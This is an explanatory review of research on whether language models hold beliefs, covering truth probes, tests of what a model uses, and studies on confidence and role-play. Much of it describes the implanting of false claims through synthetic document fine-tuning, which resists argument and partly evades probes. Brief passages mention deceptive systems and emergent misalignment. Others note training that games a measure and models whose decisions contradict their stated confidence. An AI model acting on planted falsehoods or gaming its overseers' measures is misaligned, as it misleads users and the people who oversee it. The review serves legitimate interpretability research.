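| False, affirmative | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| True, negated | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| False, negated | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A probe that adds the two values classifies every affirmative statement correctly but does no better than chance on negated ones. Researchers can separate the directions by training on both kinds of statement. This lets them read information about truth more reliably, but they still have to find out how the model uses that information.

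### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a representation can meet to varying degrees. Most correspond to one of the common-sense principles about belief.

| Condition | What it requires | Closest common-sense principle |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | Response to evidence |
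| Coherence | It is consistent across rewordings and logical combinations of sentences | Inference, and stability across wordings |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for cities, numbers and other subjects | None directly |
| Use | The model relies on it, as it would on a belief, to work out its output | Guidance of action, and sincere assertion |

Accuracy does not quite match the principle about evidence, because misleading evidence can make a false belief reasonable. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that Lewis's standard was closer to reasonableness. They prefer accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would help explain why the models perform well. The drawback is that researchers can test a probe only on settled questions, although they most want to use it on unsettled ones, such as whether artificial intelligence will surpass human intelligence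 within ten years.

Lewis's method has a counterpart to uniformity, since the realizer of belief must work in the same way for every proposition. But the platitudes don't require beliefs about cities and beliefs about numbers to look alike inside the head, and two patterns of activity that seem unrelated when tested with a simple probe may still work alike under a more general description. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and they expect better techniques to find uniformity that current ones miss. A failure of uniformity is therefore weaker evidence against belief than a failure of use.

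Herrmann and Levinstein regard use as the hardest condition to test. Honest and deceptive systems both do better with true beliefs, so an investigator cannot predict how a belief will affect a model's behavior without knowing the model's goals. Marks and Tegmark's intervention changed how a model answered true-or-false questions, but answering such questions is only a small part of what a belief affects. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a broader test. A user who wants to save money asks which of two similar record players to buy, one for $50 or one for $75. If editing the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" made it recommend the $75 player as the cheaper one, that representation would be playing part of the role of a belief.

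The conditions do not cover how a model's beliefs should change over time. Herrmann and Levinstein set this question aside, partly because researchers did not yet have good ways to measure such changes with probes.

### Implanting a false belief

All these tests start from what a model already represents, where truth, popularity and ease of verification mostly coincide. Giving a model a new false belief separates that belief from all three properties. If a model came to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, the claim would still be false, unpopular and contradicted by cookbooks. A probe would read the claim as true if it tracked the model's belief, but as false if it tracked any of those other properties.

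Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. A language model then generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, set in that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these documents together with 40,000 ordinary web texts. They compared this technique, called synthetic document fine-tuning, with AlphaEdit, which directly overwrites associations stored in the weights, and with a persuasive instruction at the start of the prompt, the most effective of 20 they tried.

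They tested generality by giving the models tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. A model with the belief about cakes had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous ones. Fine-tuning and prompting both made models use the claims in such tasks, though less so for the most absurd claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed. The fine-tuned models also answered in line with the claims in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

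Prompting and fine-tuning, the two successful methods, gave different results in tests of robustness. The researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while fine-tuned models usually kept it and some tried to persuade the opposing model. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, longer reasoning made almost no difference. Models changed their position on the claim within a single piece of reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

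The researchers trained ordinary truth probes on 200 general-knowledge questions. After either prompting or fine-tuning, these probes mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the claim it replaced as false, except when the implanted claim was absurd. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on all but one of these and 20 further topics, then tested them on the one left out, to see whether any single direction could still expose the implanted falsehoods. This test exposed most of them. The results for fine-tuning depended on how plausible the claim was to begin with.

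| Kind of claim | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often brittle | Recognized it as false |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Recognized it as false |
| Event before the model's training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed three of five |
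| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly held | Missed all |

The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Egregious claims also needed more varied training documents. For one, the share of answers that fitted the claim fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones. The success with claims about events after the training data ends is less impressive than it looks, because the false version was often already plausible to the original model.

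The stricter probes do not show that the models secretly disbelieved the claims these probes flagged. One of the probes relied partly on how ordinary a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than normal web pages do. That probe may therefore have detected traces of how the models acquired the claims, and a belief can carry such traces and still be a belief.

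### What an intervention adds to a correlation

The prompted models are the best evidence here that probing a model's internal activity is not enough to show what it believes. Ordinary probes classified the claims implanted in these models as true, but the models abandoned those claims under pressure, without the stability expected of a belief.

Implanting a claim and tracing its effects tests the role more directly, because the researchers know what changed. If the model's estimate for bakery ovens rises after it learns the 450°F claim, and nothing else has changed, the new information caused the rise. A lookup table would fail this test, because changing one entry doesn't affect the others. Varied effects are also evidence of more than memorization, since a model that had only memorized a sentence about cakes would not be expected to write different code for an oven.

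The experiments do not isolate a single state behind all these effects. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, and it could have taught the model separate habits for recipes, code and budgets. Researchers could check by finding the pattern of activity that represents the implanted temperature and editing it back to 350°F. If the recipe, the code and the budget all reverted, a single state would be producing all three effects.

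The belief role also includes responding to evidence, and here the implanted beliefs look less human. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each document warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in the egregious claims, although the model could point it out when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. Making the sources look more or less credible had no clear effect. A person who read such a notice 40,000 times would not normally believe the documents. Fine-tuning can therefore install a belief, but testing whether the model responds to evidence requires putting evidence in the prompt.

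Robustness to argument makes an implanted claim resemble knowledge, but only up to a point. A person who knows that cakes bake at 350°F will hold out against four turns of clever argument, but a model that resisted every argument would fail the principle of revision.

Implanted claims also don't always affect behavior. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed what models said when asked directly, but not what they did in downstream tasks. These subjects involve values as well as facts, which may partly explain why the results differ from those for baking temperatures.

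Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model to accept whatever claim appears in a special field of its prompt. They counted a response as a sign of belief only if the model acted on the claim without citing the field as its source. On simple questions about claims absent from training, the rate of such responses rose from 0.09 for the original model, Qwen3-8B, to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. They also estimated which words the model's internal activity favored while it answered. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared clearly when the original model processed a false claim, but not when the trained model did. However, when challenged, the trained model gave up its claims more often than models that had learned a single claim from documents.

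Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not citing the field. The rate rose further but became weaker evidence, because training had targeted what they were measuring. A model can learn to stop saying "according to the prompt" without treating the claim any differently. This is a reason to keep some measures, including internal ones, out of training.

### Beliefs that share the same weights

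An older argument suggests that there may be no separate states to find. In 1990, the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that people ordinarily think of beliefs as individual items. A person can gain or lose one and keep nearly all the rest. One belief can also cause an action while another that could have caused it plays no part. If Ana has two reasons to go to the station, to catch a train and to meet a friend, it makes sense to ask which belief made her go.

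In "Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon trained a small network to judge sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false, and trained another on the same sentences plus one more. Each network stored everything it learned in a single set of weights, and the extra sentence changed weights throughout. No part of either network held only the information about dogs, so they saw no sense in asking which stored proposition had produced a given output. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people do not have beliefs as common sense understands them. Language models also store what they learn in shared weights, so the argument seems to apply to them too.

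Lewis would reject its first step, since he was content to treat "beliefs" as a bogus plural. The distinction between stored and active beliefs matters for anyone who accepts that step. Chalmers, like Goldstein and Levinstein, locates stored beliefs in a network's weights and active ones in its activity. Two facts can share weights and still produce different patterns of activity when the model uses them.

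Recent techniques can follow those patterns. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work that traced the intermediate steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, turned inputs into outputs. The tracing showed that the model answered some questions, such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is, by combining separately stored facts. Where such a trace is reliable, it makes sense to ask which facts produced an answer and which were merely stored. That meets the requirement that beliefs be individually active. But Ramsey, Stich and Garon had already replied that patterns of activity are too brief to be beliefs, because people keep their beliefs while thinking about something else.

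The evidence about separate storage is mixed. Kevin Meng and colleagues found the layer that mattered most when a model answered that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and edited that layer's weights so that the model answered "Rome" instead. As Chalmers recounts, the edited model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". This looks more like a changed association between two names than a changed belief about where a tower is. AlphaEdit's poor results in the experiments of Slocum and colleagues suggest the same.

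They fine-tuned the models by training a small set of additional weights, which anyone can remove, and left the original weights unchanged. Even the smallest version they tried, which changes each layer in a single direction, implanted beliefs reliably if they trained it for ten times as long. A belief can therefore be a small, separate addition to a network, unlike the seventeenth sentence in the 1990 network. The separation is imperfect, because without precautions the models brought up their new claims when answering unrelated questions. Beliefs that a network acquired in its original training may also be much more entangled than those researchers added afterward.

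Stored beliefs face another difficulty. Grace Helton has argued that a state is a belief only if the believer can change it in response to strong evidence. A deployed model's weights are fixed, so its stored states cannot change, although its active states can change during a conversation. Most human beliefs are stored, but Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that on Helton's view a model might have only active beliefs.

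### A running record of attitudes

Chalmers's thought logging would do much more than test for one belief at a time. His sample log for a chess program records a goal of winning the game, a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, a goal of making that move, and the move itself. More ambitious logs would add the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism responsible for it.

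Such a log has to record whole propositions and the system's attitudes to them, because concepts alone reveal too little. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even when the log records a complete proposition, such as that a war has started, the system might believe it, want it to be true or merely suppose it.

No existing method provides all this. Researchers must choose in advance which proposition a probe will look for, so it cannot reveal an unexpected one, and they usually need to know when the proposition is true in order to train the probe. Probes also reveal little about goals. Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose what to look for in advance. They represent a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. One that researchers applied to Claude 3 Sonnet had 34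 million features, about 100 of which were active at a time, and one feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. But these features mostly correspond to concepts rather than complete propositions. Models that reason in writing produce complete propositions, sometimes along with goals, but what they write can misdescribe or omit the processes that led to the answer.

The most promising step Chalmers describes combines several probes. One identifies names in a text, another identifies countries, and a third determines which name goes with which country. Their combined output can be a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy." This works only in miniature worlds with a few fixed relations, and Chalmers expects the larger project to take decades. To avoid disputes about minds, he would let a log record "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat has. Such a log could help engineers predict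 a system's behavior, but its entries would not show that the system has beliefs in the richer, common-sense meaning of the word.

### Whether to begin inside or with behavior

Goldstein and Levinstein think that internal evidence, such as Othello-GPT and work on how models represent space, time and color, has settled that language models represent the world. They find the evidence about action inconclusive. Coding agents break a large task into parts, test their work and change plans that fail, which is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and goals. But users set those goals, many agents keep nothing between sessions, and small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein still expect the question to become easier for those who define belief by internal states, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals and comparatively little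 behavior to study.

Friedman and Duede reverse the priority, pointing out that a probe cannot distinguish belief from acceptance, philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating something as settled for present purposes. A lawyer preparing a defense may accept that the client is innocent while privately doubting it. Acceptances guide action, fit together and occur in every subject, so they could satisfy all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. But they vary with the practical situation, while beliefs respond mainly to evidence. To tell them apart, an investigator has to change the stakes and the evidence separately and watch what the system does.

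Friedman and Duede base their approach on an example from neuroscience. Some electric fish adjust their signals when they meet to avoid jamming one another. Researchers studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish, and realized that prey produce much more local signals only after watching fish hunt. When they applied local signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede propose varying the training, the standing instructions, the prompt, the available tools and the amount of earlier conversation in the context window. They would still use probes, but to test hypotheses drawn from behavior.

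Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and argue directly from what models do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, to the conclusion that models have beliefs and desires. Friedman and Duede summarize Cappelen and Dever's case against relying on internal mechanisms as follows. If a module constrained what a brain does without being part of its neural circuits, someone who recorded only the firing of neurons would never discover it, even though it would be essential to explaining how the brain works. Cappelen and Dever conclude that findings about mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting mental states.

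The example shows that investigators can look in the wrong place or at the wrong level of detail, but not that inner causes are irrelevant, since the module is itself one. An interpretationist can accept their conclusion, but Lewis can't, because the remote-controlled weather station lacks a state that plays the belief role, and only someone who looks inside it can find that out.

Friedman and Duede's objection is harder to answer, but it counts against using probes in a single setting more than against looking inside the network. Suppose an assistant reads in a patient's notes that the patient has no allergies. It repeats this in a summary but, when asked to recommend a drug, insists on checking. This behavior doesn't show whether the assistant accepted the claim for the summary without believing it, or believes it but wants more certainty before risking the patient's life. Researchers could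 first intervene on the state the probe reads to confirm that the model uses it, then run the same probe in both settings. If the reading stayed the same while the behavior changed, that would suggest the assistant believes the claim and is being cautious. If the reading fell as the stakes rose, the assistant would be better described as accepting the claim without believing it.

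## Whether a model's behavior fits one stable belief

Investigators can also look for a belief without examining the network's internals, by checking whether a single degree of belief accounts for many different things a model says and does. A doctor who thinks a patient probably has kidney disease will tend to give the diagnosis a high probability, recommend a test and accept a bet on the diagnosis at good odds. If a model's answers to such questions were unrelated, crediting it with a belief about the patient would not help predict its behavior. In an experiment based on this idea, Smolin and Wilder represent the belief as a hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, and measure how well it predicts sixteen responses.

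### One number for sixteen responses

The study tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In one domain, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In another, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and judges whether the average result was higher under condition A than condition B.

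The researchers gave the model sixteen separate prompts about each case. Three ask how likely the event is, one as a number, one on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen ask for a yes-or-no decision. One is a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other twelve form four matched triplets, each presenting the same decision in three ways.

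Each triplet has a number r, which sets both the payoff of a bet and how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. The triplet for r = 2 works as follows, where p is the probability that the patient has the disease.

| Instruction | Calculation | Yes if |
|---|---|---|
| Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% | None needed | p is at least 1/3 |
| Consider a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not | Average gain: 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 | p is above 1/3 |
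| Decide whether to screen if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm | Average cost of screening: 1 − p; of not screening: 2p | p is above 1/3 |

If p is 0.4, the bet gains 0.2 points on average, and screening has an average loss of 0.6, compared with 0.8 for not screening, so all three answers are yes. If p is 0.25, all three answers are no. The other triplets use r = 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

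For each decision, Smolin and Wilder assume that the hidden number affects the model's choice in this way:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

Here a = 1 means the model answers yes, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). For each question, α measures how inclined the model is to answer yes regardless of what it believes, and β measures how strongly its answer depends on its belief. Each question has its own α and β, which are the same for every case in a domain. The hidden number z differs from case to case but is the same for all sixteen questions. The model's threshold for a question is the value of z at which it is equally likely to answer yes or no, which occurs when logit(z) = −α/β.

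In the following illustration, α puts the threshold at 1/3 in both columns, and only β differs.

| z | Chance of yes if β = 2 | Chance of yes if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.40 | 64% | 95% |
| 0.60 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

As β grows, the model gets closer to the fixed thresholds in the frozen lake example, where 13 answers could form at most 14 patterns.

The researchers require β to be positive. If it were negative, the model would be less willing to screen patients the more strongly it believed they were ill, which only bizarre preferences could explain. If β could be positive for some questions and negative for others, one hidden number could also fit a model that screened the patients it believed were healthy and bet on the ones it believed were ill.

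### Predicting responses the researchers held back

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β on some of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions on pairs of cases in which the model had responded differently. The score was the fraction of pairs that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5.

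Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their responses. Less capable models scored much lower. The researchers also tried giving each case two hidden numbers, and tried letting z affect choices through a more flexible curve. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions, so the researchers found no sign that a second quantity, such as how alarming a case sounded, affected the responses.

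These tests still allowed the researchers to learn the model's habits for each type of question. In a harder test, they replaced the separate values of α and β with shared ones:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the threshold that the instruction implies, such as 1/3 when r = 2. They could then fit the formula to two of the three ways of presenting a decision and predict responses to the third, or do the same with the three domains. For the most capable models, the ranking score stayed close to 1, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, even when both the domain and the presentation were new. Predictions for weaker models became much less accurate.

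For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses together, measured above chance. For example, if chance is 0.50, the other responses together score 0.90, and the stated probability alone scores 0.87, then the proportion is 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%. In weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer substitute for the other responses.

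Of the three models whose thresholds the researchers plotted, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the thresholds in its instructions. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent screening decision. The researchers take no position on whether this is irrational, because a cautious person might do the same.

A good fit does not show that one state produced all sixteen responses. If sixteen good doctors each answered one question about every patient, their answers would also fit a single number for each patient, because they would all be responding to the same profile. Every prompt in the experiment told the model to reason before answering, so a strong model may work out a new estimate each time and give consistent answers for the same reason the doctors would. Whether one state produced the responses matters on Lewis's account, but not to an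 interpretationist.

### Acting against stated confidence

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found much less agreement between what models say and what they do. The study tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by asking for their confidence and then giving them a task. In one experiment, the models estimated the chances of future events, saw the odds on a prediction market, and were told to bet according to their beliefs. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet on it if the market gives it 50%. No model's bets matched its stated confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often placed most of their bets on the opposite side.

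The stronger models could do the arithmetic. When the event was a fair coin landing heads and the market gave it a 25% chance, GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount. But for a real event, unlike a fair coin, the market's odds are also evidence. A model that had said 70% might see the market at 20%, lower its own estimate to 15% and bet against the event because it had changed its mind. The experiment cannot distinguish this from ignoring a belief, since the researchers did not ask for a new estimate after showing the odds.

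This explanation does not cover their other experiments. They offered the models a search tool that reliably answered trivia questions, and told them to use it only if unsure. Models generally searched more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and for some models and measures of confidence there was none. When the researchers told models that their answers were wrong, the models were only moderately more likely to stand by the answers they were confident in. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly reports that models whose stated confidence was informative kept answering even when mistakes carried heavy penalties and declining to answer would have been better.

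The disagreement with Smolin and Wilder may be partly due to which models were tested, since weaker ones did badly in both sets of experiments. But in Pal and colleagues' experiments, consistency was not closely related to a model's strength. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no more consistent than much smaller models when users challenged its answers. Consistency was also only weakly related to calibration, with an average correlation of 0.17. A model is well calibrated if events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

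The two groups also set different standards. Suppose a model says that an event has a 60% chance but refuses a 2:1 bet on it. Given its stated probability, it should accept, because such a bet is worth taking whenever the chance is above 1/3. But if the model consistently uses a threshold of 70% instead, its belief still guides its betting, and an observer who knows the threshold can predict each choice. Smolin and Wilder's main tests allow for a shifted threshold, whereas a comparison with the ideal bet does not.

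Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, assumed as little as possible about what a model wants. They asked four models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, asked them to decide whether to say that the patient had the condition, say that the patient did not, or give no answer. If the stated probability reflects all the information about the patient's condition that the model uses to decide, then once we know the probability, the decision should not help us predict the true diagnosis. Suppose that a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of having a disease and diagnoses half of them with it. If 40 of the 100 patients it diagnosed are ill but only 20 of the other 100 are, its decisions reflect information that it left out of its stated probabilities.

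All sixteen combinations of four models and four medical tasks failed this test, but the amount of missing information was often small. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 5% to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 at each of two reasoning levels, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. As the stated probability rose, the models' choices clearly shifted in the right direction in nine combinations and in the wrong direction in one. The other six showed no clear shift either way.

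Smolin and Wilder took their two main requirements from the earlier study, which Wilder also worked on. A belief must contain all the relevant information, and choices must change as the belief changes. The two studies' results are compatible if a stated probability is an imperfect measurement of whatever guides the model's decisions. When Smolin and Wilder repeated the check for missing information using z, which draws on all sixteen responses, they found that z missed very little for capable models.

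### Probabilities that do not add up

A belief can guide decisions even if it is inconsistent with the believer's other beliefs. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a model's overall probability for a disease matched the average of its probabilities for different groups of patients. For example, suppose a model gives a patient of unknown age a 30% chance of heart disease and an equal chance of being over or under 60. If it gives a 50% chance of heart disease for a patient over 60 and 20% for a younger one, the average is 35%, so at least one of its figures must be wrong. Models often made larger errors of this kind than a simple statistical program trained on the real data, and those that did well on decisions did not necessarily do well on this check.

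*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures such errors in money. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all. If a forecaster gives rain a 60% chance and dry weather a 45% chance, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 45 cents for one worth $1 if it stays dry. Together the tickets cost $1.05 and pay exactly $1. One model's stock forecasts guaranteed the other side an average profit of about $2 per $1,000 staked, and the profit reached $10 per $1,000 in only six of 100 sets of forecasts. These beliefs are inconsistent, but few of the errors are large enough to change an ordinary decision.

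How a model responds to evidence is harder to judge. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for models to take in new evidence. Some changed the models' probabilities nearly as Bayes's theorem requires, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often did better on tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions about the world are inaccurate. Suppose a model treats a departure board as right 95% of the time, when it is actually right 80% of the time. If the model starts at 50% for the platform shown on the board, Bayes's theorem takes it to 95%, but a model that underreacts and stops at 80% has the correct probability. A state can therefore respond well to evidence without matching the exact Bayesian calculation in Lewis's simplified picture.

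Much of the inconsistency appears when researchers combine answers from separate conversations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities from different conversations often break basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. Stronger models mostly obey these rules within a single dialogue, possibly because their input includes their earlier answers and they can fit new ones to them. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models can update in a roughly Bayesian way, but do so less well as an interaction continues.

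None of this contradicts Smolin and Wilder's findings, because Smolin and Wilder ask about one unknown at a time and give the model the same information in every prompt. They did not test whether z for one claim fits with z for another, or whether z changes correctly when evidence arrives. Their results support the common-sense principle that beliefs guide action and, to some extent, the principle of stability across wordings. Testing the principles of inference and revision requires the other kinds of test. As Smolin and Wilder point out, people also break the rules of probability and respond to framing, but we do not conclude that people have no beliefs.

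### Whether these methods measure confidence

All these studies assume that what a model says or does can reveal its degree of belief, or credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, doubt this. They think researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally, and that models may well have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. But even if models have them, the usual ways of measuring them may not work.

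The simplest way to measure a model's credence is to ask the model for it. But the program that picks tokens is partly random, so a model that outputs "75%" might have output "90%" on another attempt. Researchers can instead ask the model a factual question many times. If 95 of 100 answers to "Who directed *Fight Club*?" are "David Fincher", they might infer a credence of about 95%.

The result then depends on settings that the user chooses. One setting, called temperature, controls how strongly the program favors likely tokens over unlikely ones. If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers and "Yes" has a probability of 75% at a temperature of 1, its probability rises to 90% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 63% at 2, although the network has not changed. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all the possible tokens, which removes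 the distortion. But a person who is 75% sure of something does not deny it a quarter of the time, and Keeling and Street still see no clear reason why the share of "Yes" answers should equal the model's degree of belief.

A third method reads token probabilities directly, but these are probabilities of words, not propositions. Suppose a model is about to answer whether Fincher directed the film, and its probabilities are 50% for "Yes", 10% for "Absolutely", 20% for "No", 15% for "Probably" and 5% for irrelevant words. Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 50%. Adding "Absolutely" gives 60%, and ignoring everything except "Yes", "Absolutely" and "No" gives 60 / 80, or 75%. None of these figures accounts for "Probably", which also expresses confidence. The probabilities may also change when someone rewords the question.

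Smolin and Wilder's approach answers part of this objection. They treat each response, sampled at a temperature of 1, as a fallible measurement and check it against fifteen others. A stated probability that predicts a model's screening decisions and bets carries information relevant to those choices, even if nobody knows how it does so.

Their method is less informative about the exact level of confidence, because they set the scale of z by assuming that the model's stated probability equals z on average. If training had taught a model to say "60%" whenever it chose as someone 80% sure would, z would be about 0.6, and the model's thresholds would look too low. The agreement between stated and instructed thresholds in the strongest models is evidence against a large distortion of this kind.

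Keeling and Street also take a credence to be a real mental state that helps cause behavior, not a number that an observer can use to summarize choices. z is a number of this kind, so even a perfect fit would not show whether the network contains anything that corresponds to it. The studies of internal activity address this question, and z could give researchers something specific to look for.

### The weights, the conversation and the character

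So far "the model" has stood for whatever has the belief. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model, a set of weights, from an instance, which is the model together with the text in its context window. They also mention the model while it plays a particular character. For these options they cite Chalmers, Beckmann and Butlin's *Where Is the Mind?* (2026), which is about personas and how to count minds in language models, and Goldstein and Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025).

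Chalmers argues that we talk to a "virtual" entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, whose characters have separate memories for work and home. On his view, two users who open new chats with the same model are talking to two different things, each with its own quasi-beliefs. Goldstein and Lederman start from interpretationism, which suggests choosing the candidate that lets us predict the most.

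Smolin and Wilder compared weights and instances in this way. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases in each domain without naming a probability. Each model produced five separate pieces of reasoning per case, and was asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. If one line of thought about a Werewolf player led to answers around 20% and another to answers around 60%, reporting 40% as the model's belief would be misleading.

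They then collected all sixteen responses after each piece of reasoning. Responses that followed one piece usually helped to predict those that followed another, as expected if instances share much of what they know. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when all the responses followed the same piece. The sixteen independent doctors could not produce this improvement unless they had all read the same colleague's notes first, because otherwise only the patient would connect their answers. An instance's written reasoning plays the part of those notes. It affects many later responses, so it is plausibly part of the realizer of the belief, like an entry in an agent's memory file.

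This helps with Lewis's demand that a single thing play each role, because the demand applies within each system, and each conversation is a separate system. If two conversations reach different conclusions about the same player, each has its own belief, just as two weather stations of the same design can have different sentences in their memory files. The weights do not then have two conflicting beliefs. Nearly every instance agrees on facts that training left in the weights, such as that Paris is the capital of France, so it does no harm to say that the model believes them.

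### Whether a character's beliefs are the model's

When a model plays a character, it can also be unclear whether the model's belief is what it says in the role or what it would say in its own voice. For example, a model playing Charles Darwin may say that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, although it would otherwise deny this. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied ten historical figures and five general types from past eras. For each, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Comparing the two sets shows whether a change during role-play is specific to what the character believed.

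They produced the characters by describing them in the prompt, giving examples of biographical answers, or fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character. They also used a longer process called Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written account of the character's outlook and then on descriptions of itself in that role. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

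The researchers used a truth probe to measure how far each method moved false statements, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also had the model assert a false claim and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They then asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were as follows.

| Method | Shift on the probe | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
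|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not strictly comparable because it concerns different statements. Its probe result covers false claims about historical atrocities and the people responsible for them.

Ordinary fine-tuning produced convincing characters. The models gave the character's identity in 98% of answers to questions about who they were, and often stayed in character while withdrawing a claim. But they defended 65% of the true statements the character would have accepted and only 14% of the false ones. The real Darwin would have had no reason to treat the two so differently. The difference suggests that which claims a model defended depended on what it represents as true today, not on the character's outlook.

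The probe results are less conclusive on their own. On Llama, the false statements that the characters would have believed scored about 0.38 even before fine-tuning, perhaps because they sound plausible. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track plausibility or coherence. A statement's score correlated only weakly (0.21) with whether the fine-tuned model would defend it.

When a model plays Darwin after ordinary fine-tuning, one state leads it to say that the aether exists, and another leads it to back down and reason as a modern person would. On Lewis's account, a term can name whatever most nearly fits its role. The state behind the modern reasoning fits the principles of inference and stability better, so it is the better candidate for the model's belief, and the remark about the aether is more like an actor's line.

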